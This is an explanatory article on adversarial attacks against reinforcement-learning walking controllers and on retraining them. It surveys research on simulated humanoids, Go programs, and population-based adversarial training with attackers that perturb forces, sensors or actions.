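# Retraining a walking controller against learned attackers, and testing it against new ones

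## How a walking controller is attacked, retrained and attacked again

A walking controller is the program that turns what a legged robot senses into movements of its joints. Many research groups now train neural networks as controllers in simulation, then install them on real robots that they hope to use for transport, underground inspection and rescue. The best controllers keep a four-legged robot upright in caves and on snowy mountains, but nobody can tell from a network's weights which push or faulty sensor reading would make the robot fall. Researchers can search for these weaknesses by training a second network, the attacker, to make the robot fall. They can then retrain the controller against that attacker and train a new attacker against the improved controller.

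The *controller* is the network that papers call the policy, or the victim when it is under attack. The *attacker* is a second network, which papers call the adversary. A *hardened controller* has had extra training against attackers, and a *re-attack* tests it with new attackers trained from scratch against it. Several groups published experiments of this kind between 2019 and 2026, some only in simulation and some on real robots. Not all of them ran the whole cycle of attack, retraining and re-attack, and their results differed.

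### Learning to walk in simulation

These controllers learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At time step $t$ the robot and its surroundings are in a state $s_t$. The controller, written $\pi$, receives that state (or as much of it as the sensors report) and outputs an action $a_t$. The simulator then draws the next state from the transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and computes a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$, a number that is high when the robot does what its designers intended. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The sum of the rewards from one run is the return. Training looks for the controller with the highest expected return:

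$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less than immediate ones.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a walking controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. Its inputs are the velocity of the body, the direction of gravity, the angles and speeds of the joints, the controller's own previous action and 108 measurements of the ground nearby. Its outputs are target positions for the joints. A simple feedback rule, the PD (proportional-derivative) controller, turns the gap between target and actual position into motor torque. The main terms of the nine-term reward encourage following the commanded velocity, and others penalize high torques, abrupt changes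 and collisions. The controller acts 50 times a second, and a run ends when the body hits the ground or after 20 seconds. With thousands of simulated robots practising in parallel on one graphics card, training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for uneven ground. Training this fast makes repeated attack and retraining practical, since each round adds at least two training runs.

Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current controller to collect a batch of experience and adjusting the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value (20% in Schulman and colleagues' best setting), moving it further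 in the same direction brings no gain, so a single batch is unlikely to ruin the controller. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random controller gets 0 and the best result gets 1, they measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

### Random disturbances, and what they miss

No simulator matches the robot exactly. Designers usually compensate with domain randomization, drawing the simulator's friction, masses, noise and pushes at random so that the controller trains in thousands of slightly different worlds. They hope that a controller that copes with enough variety in training will be more likely to cope with real conditions it has never encountered, as the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) explains. *BarlowWalk* (2025), a typical example, randomizes the robot's centre of mass, its motor power, the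 friction of the ground and the forces on its torso. Rudin and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from between 0.5 and 1.25 and added sensor noise modelled on measurements from the real robot. They also pushed each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction.

Random sampling doesn't target the controller's weak points. If a disturbance can push left or right at each of 50 control steps per second, one second allows $2^{50}$ different sequences, about a million billion. If only a tiny share of them topple the robot, random sampling will almost never find one. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar hypothesis for why randomized training leaves weaknesses behind. Stronger randomization is not an easy fix, because too much of it makes the controller worse at its ordinary task, as *Learning Robust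 Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### What an attacker may change

An attacker needs rules, and the attack space supplies them. It consists of the quantities the attacker may alter, with limits on how far and how fast. Work on legged robots has used five main kinds:

- **External force.** A push on the body resembles a shove from a passer-by, and a force on a foot resembles a stumble or a slip. Shi and colleagues allowed up to 100 N on each horizontal axis of the body in one experiment and 15 N on the feet in another.
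- **Sensed orientation.** The robot estimates its tilt from an inertial sensor and a model of its own movement, and the estimate drifts. An upright robot might receive a reading of three degrees of lean. Shi and colleagues recorded errors of almost that size on a flat indoor floor.
- **Joint sensing.** A badly calibrated encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, might report a knee as more bent than it is. Shi and colleagues left this kind out because modern encoders have negligible errors. Zhang and colleagues included joint readings among the signals their attacker could shift.
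- **Command.** An operator might jerk the joystick from forward to reverse. Shi and colleagues let the attacker choose velocity commands of up to 0.5 m/s in any horizontal direction.
- **Action.** A worn or lagging motor delivers something other than what the controller asked for. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) describes attacks on the actuators of a simulated four-legged robot, and Zhang and colleagues altered the controller's outputs, the settings of the PD rule and the joint torques.

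For sensor attacks, the limit is usually a bound $\epsilon$ on the error in each reading, so the attacker may replace $s$ with any $\tilde{s}$ for which $\|\tilde{s}-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. Choosing the limit takes judgement because an attack can be too strong to be informative. As Shi and colleagues remark, a force of 10,000 N will knock over any 50-kg robot. They based their ranges on experience with robots in the field. In their main experiment, they also limited the change per control step to a tenth of the maximum, so an attack needs at least 0.2 seconds to build from zero to full strength. Every claim that a controller is robust depends on such limits, even if they are not stated.

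Some attackers have no direct control over the robot. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated contests in which the attacker moves the joints of an opposing robot and can alter what the victim senses only through the position of that opposing robot's body.

### Why the attack is an ordinary learning problem

With a controller and an attacker both acting, there are two players, and the mathematics of games with two learners is awkward. Gleave and colleagues remove the difficulty by holding the controller fixed. Take one control step under attack. The attacker receives the state and outputs a disturbance $\delta$, made up of a shift $\delta_s$ to the sensor readings and a shift $\delta_a$ to the action. The controller receives $s+\delta_s$ and outputs $a$. The simulator executes $a+\delta_a$ and returns the next state. If the controller's weights never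 change, everything after the attacker's output is one fixed random process, with transition probabilities that Zhang and colleagues write as

$$P_{\text{att}}(s'\mid s,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta_s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a+\delta_a)\big].$$

A push enters in the same way, as one more input to $P$. From the attacker's side the frozen controller is part of the environment, on the same footing as gravity and friction. (If the controller has a memory, the contents of that memory become part of the state.) What remains is an MDP with one learner, the attacker $\nu$, which training adjusts to maximise its own expected return:

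$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{att}}(s_0,\delta_0)+\gamma R_{\text{att}}(s_1,\delta_1)+\gamma^{2}R_{\text{att}}(s_2,\delta_2)+\cdots\big]$$

PPO solves this problem as easily as it solves walking, with no change to the algorithm. Gleave et al., Shi et al. and Zhang et al. all used it to train their attackers. Training an attacker doesn't require access to the controller's weights, only the ability to run the controller and observe what happens.

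The attacker's reward $R_{\text{att}}$ can be defined in different ways. In a zero-sum set-up, it is the exact negative of the controller's reward. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this set-up and applies the same reduction to attacks on actions alone. For quadrupeds, Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the attacker when the robot fell.

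Freezing the controller matches practice. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then stop changing it so that later training cannot introduce new faults. The word "maximise" is a weaker point in the method, because PPO is not guaranteed to find the best attacker, even though one exists in principle for any fixed controller.

### The cycle

The full procedure has six steps.

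1. Train a controller by reinforcement learning, usually with domain randomization.
2. Freeze its weights.
3. Train an attacker against the frozen controller, within a chosen attack space.
4. Finetune the controller, with attacks in some or all of its practice runs.
5. Freeze the hardened controller.
6. Train a fresh attacker against it, starting from random weights. If the attacker succeeds, return to step 4 with the new attacks.

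In step 4, Shi and colleagues retrain the controller from its existing weights, with the same reward. They replace the random disturbances with attacks in a portion of the runs and leave the other runs as they were in the original training. The portion has to be chosen carefully, because a controller that falls too often during training can settle into an over-cautious gait.

Step 6 tests the retraining most clearly when it uses the same attack space as step 3. If the researchers widen the attack space, a fall may result from failed retraining or from a disturbance that the retraining never included.

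Alternating training switches quickly between training the attacker and retraining the controller. Zhang and colleagues start with a trained controller and a random attacker. The attacker learns for a set number of updates while the controller stays "fixed and embedded into the environment", then the controller learns for a set number of updates while the attacker stays fixed. They repeat this cycle many times. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) named this scheme ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries, and it is still used. Joint training instead updates both networks from the same runs, so neither ever faces a fixed environment.

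Alternating training freezes the controller only briefly while the attacker learns. In the ATLA settings of *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robust training methods, the attacker gets one update per block on five of six tasks. It keeps what it learned in earlier blocks, but it has little time to find the flaws in any one version of the controller. The controller has also trained against every stage of that attacker, so good results against the final attacker don't show how the finished controller would perform against a new one. To test that, researchers still have to carry out steps 5 and 6.

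### Three different tests

A sentence such as "the finetuned controller resists adversarial attacks" can describe three quite different tests, and papers often run them together.

The easiest test is to attack the controller again with the attacker it was finetuned against. If the robot still falls, the finetuning failed even against that attacker. If it stays up, the controller can handle this attacker, but its response may not work against any other.

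Researchers can also test the hardened controller with a transferred attacker, which was trained against a different controller and is run unchanged. The hardened controller has not trained against this attacker. If it falls, the two controllers share a weakness. If it stays upright, the result is hard to interpret, because the attacker may exploit habits that only the other controller had. Transfer is more informative in the opposite direction. When a new attacker beats the hardened controller, researchers can run it on the original controller to see whether the weakness existed before retraining or appeared with it.

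A fresh attacker is trained against the hardened controller. If it succeeds, the controller still has a weakness, regardless of the quality of the test. A failed attack is better evidence for the controller than either of the other tests can give, though a badly trained attacker would also fail. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the training settings that produce the strongest attackers against one controller are often ineffective against another, so a fair re-attack includes a new search for good settings. Gleave and colleagues ran the old attacker and fresh attackers against the same retrained runner, then tested the fresh ones against the original runner.

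Experiments also use different scores. Those with two competing robots report the attacker's win rate. Studies of walking robots use the success rate, the error in following commands, or the smallest force that topples the robot. Benchmark studies tend to use the worst-case return and conditional value at risk (CVaR), an average over the worst attackers. All of these scores are proxies for exploitability, which is how badly the controller does against the best possible attacker in the attack space.

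## Simulated humanoids: a retrained runner meets a new blocker

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues attacked a simulated humanoid's controller, retrained it, and attacked it again with a new attacker, which won at least as often as the first one had. Each attacker was a second humanoid rather than a force or a faulty sensor. The retrained controller had become very good at beating the attacker it had practised against, so a test against that attacker alone would have made the retraining look successful.

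### The game and the first attack

The contest, You Shall Not Pass, takes place in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there, so the game is zero-sum. Each controller receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of the other humanoid's joints.

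Gleave and colleagues used a runner that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had released, so that nobody could blame the result on a badly trained victim. OpenAI's controllers had learned by self-play, practising against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The runner had therefore spent its whole training facing a blocker that was trying to beat it, which sounds like good protection. Gleave recalled in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that the OpenAI team had also applied random forces to one of its controllers, which coped well.

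Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained five new blockers against it, each from different random weights. Training each one with PPO took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, and about eight hours on four processor cores. The blockers received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. They got no reward for standing up, getting in the way or touching the runner. The researchers kept the best blocker and scored it over 1,000 games. It won 86% of them, compared with 47% for the normal blocker, which had learned alongside the runner in self-play.

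The attacker drops to the ground and stays there, twisting its limbs into odd positions, and the runner falls over without the two robots touching. The Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* rebuilt the attack using the same method. Its blocker won 71% of games, a lower rate than the original attack's, also by falling down and moving seemingly at random.

### Blindfolding the runner

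Unfamiliarity alone doesn't make the runner lose, though it may never have met a blocker on the floor before. Gleave and colleagues tested it against a blocker that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints, and each won less than 1% of games.

Their masked-victim test then isolated the cause. They left the runner's weights unchanged but replaced the blocker's joint positions in its input with constant values typical of the start of a game. The masked runner beat the attacker in 99% of games. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of games instead of 47%, because it could no longer react to an opponent that was actually in its way.

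Only the information about the blocker had changed, so the attacker must win through that information. In effect, one robot carries out a sensor attack on the other by moving its body. Gleave told Filan that nobody understood the mechanism well, but his best guess was that self-play teaches a controller to respond to cues in the opponent's posture. If the opponent pushes such a cue to an extreme, a normally sensible response may become large enough to upset the controller's balance.

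Gleave and colleagues ran the attack in two versions of a sumo game, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants", and the attacker won far less often among the ants. They had expected this because an ant's joint positions make up only 15 numbers of its opponent's input, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, which leaves less room for a confusing posture. But an ant is also much harder to topple. Gleave pointed out to Filan that its four legs and low centre of mass keep it upright under almost any constant joint torque. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the humanoid figures probably overstate how easily this sort of attack would topple a four-legged robot.

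Extensive self-play may have missed the weakness because two players that learn together can share a blind spot, which neither has any reason to fix if the other never exploits it. Gleave told Filan that his group had taken a normal opponent, which already won many of its games, and trained it further against the frozen victim with the same attack method. It did not improve, although blockers that started from random weights found the weakness. This is a reason to start a re-attack from scratch, since an attacker that starts from a trained policy may settle on a strategy close to the one it already has.

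### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues finetuned the runner in two ways. In the first, it played every practice game against the attacker. In the second, it faced either the attacker or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that the runner in the mixed version played half its games against each opponent over 20 million steps, as much experience as the attacker had needed.

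Both versions worked against the old attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. (The paper gives the starting figure as 86% in some places and 87% in others, and the normal blocker's as 47% or 48%.) The versions differed in how much of its earlier skill the runner kept. The runner that practised against the attacker alone lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a common problem in finetuning because the same weights are used for both tasks, and training doesn't penalize the loss of the old skill when the practice games include no normal blockers.

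Mixed practice mostly prevented the forgetting, but the normal blocker's wins still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate. The masked runner's results fit that idea, since ignoring the opponent altogether made it almost immune to the attacker but easy for the normal blocker to beat. The finetuned runner's results fall between those of the original and masked runners, as one would expect if it had learned to react less to the blocker's posture.

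### The re-attack

Gleave and colleagues then attacked each retrained runner again, using the same method and the same attack space. The new blockers won at least as often as the first attacker had. Slides from one of their talks give win rates for one of the two retrained runners, without identifying which. The old attacker won 11% of games against this runner, and the new attacker won 88%.

The new attackers won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had won without touching it.

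In the same slides, the new attacker also won 76% of games against the original runner, so the finetuning did not create the runner's weakness to tripping. The first search found a different attack, perhaps because that one was easier to learn or because it won slightly more often (86% against the original runner).

### A failed defence, or a partial one?

On the win rates alone, the defence failed, because the retrained runner was as vulnerable to a new blocker as the original had been and lost somewhat more games against ordinary opponents.

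Gleave and colleagues were more hopeful about their result. They think the finetuning protects against attacks that confuse the runner, because the new attacker had to resort to physical interference. Gleave called the retrained runner "meaningfully more robust", but said it might have undiscovered failure modes. An early article in MIT Technology Review said this kind of attack might be easier to defend against than others.

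This argument has some merit. Tripping is a legitimate way to block a runner, and even a perfect runner might lose many games to a blocker that was good at it. Nobody knows how often the best possible runner would beat the best possible blocker, so it isn't clear how much of the 88% is due to flaws in the runner. A robot that falls when something catches its legs is also less worrying than one that falls when it sees a strange posture.

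The evidence that the confusing attacks have gone is weak, though, because PPO can miss attacks that would work. Tripping would have beaten the original runner in about three games out of four, yet the first search did not produce it. The second search could likewise have missed a confusing posture that defeats the retrained runner. Gleave told Filan that searching for attackers is a good way of testing but can never show that one has found them all.

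Gleave and colleagues also stopped after one round. They didn't finetune the runner again on the blockers that tripped it, so their results don't show whether more rounds would have helped. They thought more rounds might help, and proposed training the controller against a growing pool of opponents. Their figures come from one game, You Shall Not Pass, and the only runner OpenAI had released for it.

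### Later work on the same game

In a follow-up project, HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*, the attacker and the runner trained in alternating bursts, which grew exponentially longer to give each side more time to learn to counter the other. The runs produced new ways of winning, including splits and knocking the runner down with a hand, but longer bursts did not reliably produce a more robust runner.

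*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) shows that a retrained runner's score against one attacker is a poor guide to its score against another. The paper retrained runners for You Shall Not Pass against several different attackers, each mixed with the same baseline attacker. All five runners did about equally well against the baseline, winning between 62% and 72% of games, but their win rates against one of the paper's newer attackers ranged from 33% to 88%. Neither of these tests used a fresh attacker.

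By 2022 Gleave himself considered the first defence too narrow. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) wrote that earlier adversarial training had made the victim robust to a specific attacker but left it open to new ones. They conjectured that the victim had faced too little variety in training, so they trained it against a population of opponents instead.

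Another approach is to look for a mathematical guarantee. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit a player that follows its equilibrium strategy. *PATROL* presents a training method that searches for such an equilibrium, and claims the first provable defence against these attacks in two-player games. Other researchers seek guarantees by having the controller and its attacker learn at very different speeds.

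### Nine rounds in the game of Go

Researchers ran the cycle for much longer in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo through nine rounds of retraining and attack. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained further against the retrained KataGo. KataGo soon beat each attacker it practised against in more than 95% of games, and its final version beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker,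 which trained against that final version, still won 42% of games even when KataGo searched through 65,536 steps of play before each move. A separate attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

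These results count against the more hopeful reading of the runner experiment, where finetuning seemed to block one kind of attack and force the next attacker to use another. In Go, every attacker in the nine rounds, as well as the separate one, still captured a ring. The attacks differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, but a human player would hardly notice. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what KataGo learned about one version of the attack did not carry over smoothly to the next.

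Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go partly because it should be an easy case, with a superhuman program and a short list of legal moves each turn. But it is harder than walking under attack in one respect, because the opponent may play any legal move for a whole game. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass has similar freedom, since it may put its body into any posture the simulator allows. An attacker that can only push a robot with a limited force has far fewer options, so retraining has less to cover. Tseng and colleagues still expect that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They were held back by the computing needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times as much as they used to train KataGo to resist them.

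## Simulated hoppers, cheetahs and ants: one attacker or several in training

Two years before the runner experiment, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots against attackers that could only push them (*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). They trained each controller alongside an attacker from the start, instead of retraining a finished controller. Later researchers found that a controller can overfit to a single attacker, and tried training it with several.

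### One attacker that pushes

Pinto and colleagues wanted controllers that would still work when conditions differed from those in the simulator. They reasoned that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force on the robot. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, extra drag acts on the robot's feet. A controller that can withstand any force up to some limit should therefore cope with wrong simulated values for friction or mass.

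Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the controller's expected return when the controller $\pi$ acts under attack from $\nu$. The set-up is zero-sum, and Pinto and colleagues looked for the controller whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi,\nu)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks, so they approximated the solution by starting the controller and the attacker from random weights and training them in turns. The attacker has to keep learning because a controller that always faced the same pushes might learn to counter only those.

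The experiments used five standard simulated machines in MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two legs, and Half-Cheetah has a long torso on two legs. All three move only within a vertical plane. The other two were a swimmer and a pole balanced on a cart. The attacker could apply forces to Hopper's foot, to both of Walker2d's feet, and to Half-Cheetah's torso and feet. It used easily recognisable tactics, such as pushing against Hopper's forward motion in the air and pulling up on the foot on the ground to reduce its grip.

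For each robot, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers with an attacker and 50 without, each starting from different random weights. Tested without an attacker, the best Half-Cheetah controller trained with one had a return of 5,444, against 5,093 for the best trained without. For Walker2d, the best returns were 5,854 with an attacker in training and 5,418 without. The two methods were about equal on Hopper and the swimmer. The controllers trained with an attacker were also more robust to changes in the robot's mass or the friction after training.

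Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished controllers, trained with and without an attacker, and trained new attackers against them. The controllers that had trained with an attacker got higher returns, so that training had helped. But they did not compare the new attackers with the old ones, so their results don't show how much of each controller's skill was specific to the attacker it had trained with.

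### How one attacker can teach a robot to lean

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) illustrate the risk of training against a single attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. In their example, a robot is learning to walk east while an attacker produces a wind from the north or the south. If the attacker settles on a north wind, the robot learns to push north at every step. It keeps pushing north when the wind stops, which may make it unstable, and a south wind would make the problem worse.

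A made-up example shows why the attacker doesn't switch sides. Let the wind $w$ range from −1 (full south) to 1 (full north), let $l$ be the robot's learned lean, and let the error $|w-l|$ measure how far off balance it is. Against a steady wind of 1, the robot might learn a lean of 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.1. Reversing the wind to −1 would raise the error to 1.9. But training changes the attacker in small steps, and a slightly weaker north wind of 0.95 would reduce the error to 0.05. The attacker therefore stays at 1, and the training appears to have finished. A robot with no lean would have an error of 1 against this attacker, so it would look much worse at the end of training. But its error could never exceed 1 in any wind, which makes it the better solution to the max-min problem.

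If the attacker did find the south wind, the robot could learn to lean south instead, and the two might keep switching between north and south. Making the attacker's output random doesn't help much. Attackers of this kind usually draw each output from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can still lean against the average wind, and if it is wide, the gusts cancel out over time. Either way, the robot doesn't learn that a strong wind might blow from either side for a whole run.

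### Training against a population

Vinitsky and colleagues' solution is to train the controller with several attackers, each of which can specialise in a different disturbance. Their attackers alter actions instead of applying forces to the body. With $n$ attackers, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu_1}\cdots\min_{\nu_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\nu_i)$$

and the training works as follows.

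1. Give the controller and all $n$ attackers random starting weights.
2. Before each practice run, choose one attacker at random, with equal chances. It stays for the whole run.
3. At every control step, both networks receive the same state. The simulator adds the attacker's output, limited to ±0.25 per joint, to the controller's action, limited to ±1.
4. After a batch of 100,000 steps, use PPO to update the controller on all the runs, and each attacker only on the runs in which it took part.
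5. Repeat 700 times.

The simulator applies the two limits separately. If it limited only the sum, the controller could cancel the attack by keeping its own action at the maximum.

In the wind example, once the robot leans against one attacker, another can gain by blowing from the other side. The controller has no memory, so it cannot work out which attacker it is facing and has to walk in a way that withstands all of them. The reward does not make the attackers differ from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and the randomness of training for that, and found them sufficient.

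### Swapping attackers between runs

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, then tested each controller against the attackers from the other runs as well as its own. They ran 20 trials for each pairing.

Controllers trained with one attacker had high returns against that attacker but very low returns against attackers from other runs. The return at the end of training, which a researcher would normally report, did not show this weakness. Controllers trained with three attackers did about as well against other runs' attackers as against their own.

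These attackers were transferred rather than fresh, and poor returns against transferred attackers are always stronger evidence than good ones. The poor returns are conclusive. Every attacker obeyed the same limits, so each of these controllers had a weakness within the attack space it had trained for. The good returns are less certain, also because each three-attacker score was an average over a run's three attackers, which could hide a single effective one. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that attackers in a population may simply be weaker, but they point to the controllers' better performance under changed friction and mass as a sign that the improvement is real.

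### Changed friction and mass

For those tests, they trained ten controllers per method on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. They first varied torso mass and overall friction, and used the results to choose training settings. They then ran eight held-out tests with unfamiliar combinations, in which some parts of the robot or the floor had the highest friction in the range and the others had the lowest. For comparison, they trained controllers by domain randomization on the same ranges of friction and mass. This gave domain randomization an advantage, since the attackers could alter only actions, not friction or mass.

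Mean returns in the held-out tests of Vinitsky and colleagues were:

| Robot | No attacker | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several attackers helped most on Hopper, where using three gave more than three times the return of plain training and nearly matched domain randomization. On Ant, the number of attackers made almost no difference. A single attacker did not reliably help even on Hopper. In the earlier tests, where friction varied over the whole robot at once, training against one attacker gave a mean return of 1,094, slightly below the 1,182 of plain training.

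Hopper's average also combines very different results. In five of the eight tests, the controllers trained with three attackers scored between 2,080 and 2,240, compared with 1,560 to 1,650 for domain randomization. In the other three, they scored only about 600, hardly better than plain training, while domain randomization stayed near 1,700. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an attacker acting through the robot's joints can imitate only some changes to the physics, and that the changes in their held-out tests may not be among them.

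Domain randomization failed on Half-Cheetah, with a return about a third below that of plain training. The controller did badly even within the range of conditions it had trained on. It had become good at low friction at the expense of everything else. This can happen because domain randomization maximises average return, so a large gain in some conditions can outweigh losses in others. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. A badly chosen range can therefore produce a worse controller than no randomization. The methods with attackers did not have this problem, though they also depend on a limit that the designer has to choose.

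### Why more attackers stopped helping

On Hopper, performance in the held-out tests rose up to three attackers and then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven because their machines ran out of memory. They kept the total amount of practice at 70 million steps, so a single attacker learns from all of it, each of three attackers from about 23 million steps, and each of eleven from about 6 million. With many attackers, the controller spends much of its training against poorly trained ones and may learn to exploit their mistakes. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that this caused the decline but did not prove it. Half-Cheetah did better with five attackers than with three.

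They were also unsure why populations help. One possibility is that the best solution involves an attacker that chooses at random among several strategies, which a population can imitate but a single ordinary attacker cannot. In that case, giving one attacker a random number as an extra input might work just as well. Another possibility is that having several attackers makes it more likely that one of them is strong.

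Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, offer a proof that favours an explanation based on the search. For any fixed controller, the worst that the best of $m$ attackers can do is the same as the worst that one attacker can do:

$$\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m}\ \min_{i}\ J(\pi,\nu_i)=\min_{\nu}\ J(\pi,\nu)$$

The same holds for Vinitsky and colleagues' average, because each term in the sum can reach its minimum separately. If training always found the strongest attacker, one would be enough. Several attackers help because training often gets stuck, as in the wind example, and training from different starting points gets stuck in different places.

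When training averages over eleven attackers, however, the most dangerous one appears in only an eleventh of the runs. Dong and colleagues therefore rank the attackers by the damage they do, update only the $k$ most damaging, and train the controller only against those. This amounts to maximising the CVaR over the population. Using several attackers instead of only the worst one also limits the influence of any single attack that would be very unlikely in practice and could make the controller too cautious.

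Dong and colleagues also tried to calculate how many attackers a population needs. They show that a sufficiently varied set will contain an attacker within $\epsilon$ of the strongest, and take the number needed to be roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon$. But their theorem gives only a minimum size for such a set, so the true number could be far larger. They also concede that building the set is impractical.

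### Fresh attackers against a population-trained controller

Dong and colleagues trained controllers with no attacker, with one attacker, with a population of attackers used equally, and with a population from which only the few worst for the controller took part. They then froze each controller and trained new attackers against it from ten random starting points, a test that the swaps could not replace. The attackers applied forces to the body, as in Pinto and colleagues' experiments.

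The table gives the returns that Dong and colleagues measured under these fresh attacks, on a normalized scale:

| Robot | No attacker in training | One | Population, all used equally | Population, worst few only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Training with one attacker helped modestly on Hopper and made essentially no difference on the cheetah and ant. This is consistent with Pinto and colleagues' finding that controllers trained this way did better than those trained without an attacker, but it suggests the benefit is small.

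On Hopper, training against an ordinary population of attackers worked clearly better than training against one. New attackers reduced the population-trained controller's return by about a sixth, from 0.84 without disturbance to 0.70. On Half-Cheetah, they reduced it by about two thirds, from 0.76 to 0.24, and results varied so much between training runs that the advantage over one attacker may be chance. The Walker2d comparison is less useful because Dong and colleagues' population-trained controller had probably trained badly. It scored only 0.43 without disturbance, half as much as the plain controller.

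Concentrating on the worst attackers gave the best result on every robot, but Dong and colleagues were proposing this method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. New attackers still cut the method's Half-Cheetah return from 0.87 to 0.52. Controllers trained with several attackers can be much harder to defeat than those trained with one, but a new attacker can still do considerable damage within the same limits.

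### Leagues of opponents for legged robots

Recent work on legged robots has used populations of opponents mainly in contests between two robots. In these contests, the population is usually a league of saved earlier versions of the controller. A league requires less training than a separate population because training the controller already produces the opponents, but they are all versions of the controller they are supposed to challenge and may share its blind spots.

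Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained two simulated Unitree G1 humanoids to play tag, drawing opponents from a league of 32 saved versions of the controller. If the current controller beats an opponent with probability $p$, the chance of selecting that opponent next is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Practice therefore concentrates on the hardest opponents, much as in Dong and colleagues' method. The robots learned to lunge, dodge and dive. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, levelled off early, after which the advantage alternated between the pursuer and the evader. Hogg and colleagues calculated the rating only from games within the league, so it doesn't measure how the controller would perform against opponents from outside it. They also warn that some of the unusual movements may exploit errors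 in the simulator.

In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated ants to wrestle and fence, robot arms to play air hockey, and G1 humanoids to box, all against saved versions of their own controllers. The opponent was the latest version in 60% to 80% of games and an older one in the rest. The final controllers won or drew more than half their games against every saved version. Four people also controlled an ant in five sumo matches each against the final controller, and won two of the 20. Unlike the saved versions, these players had no part in the training, but five games gave them little time to look for a weakness.

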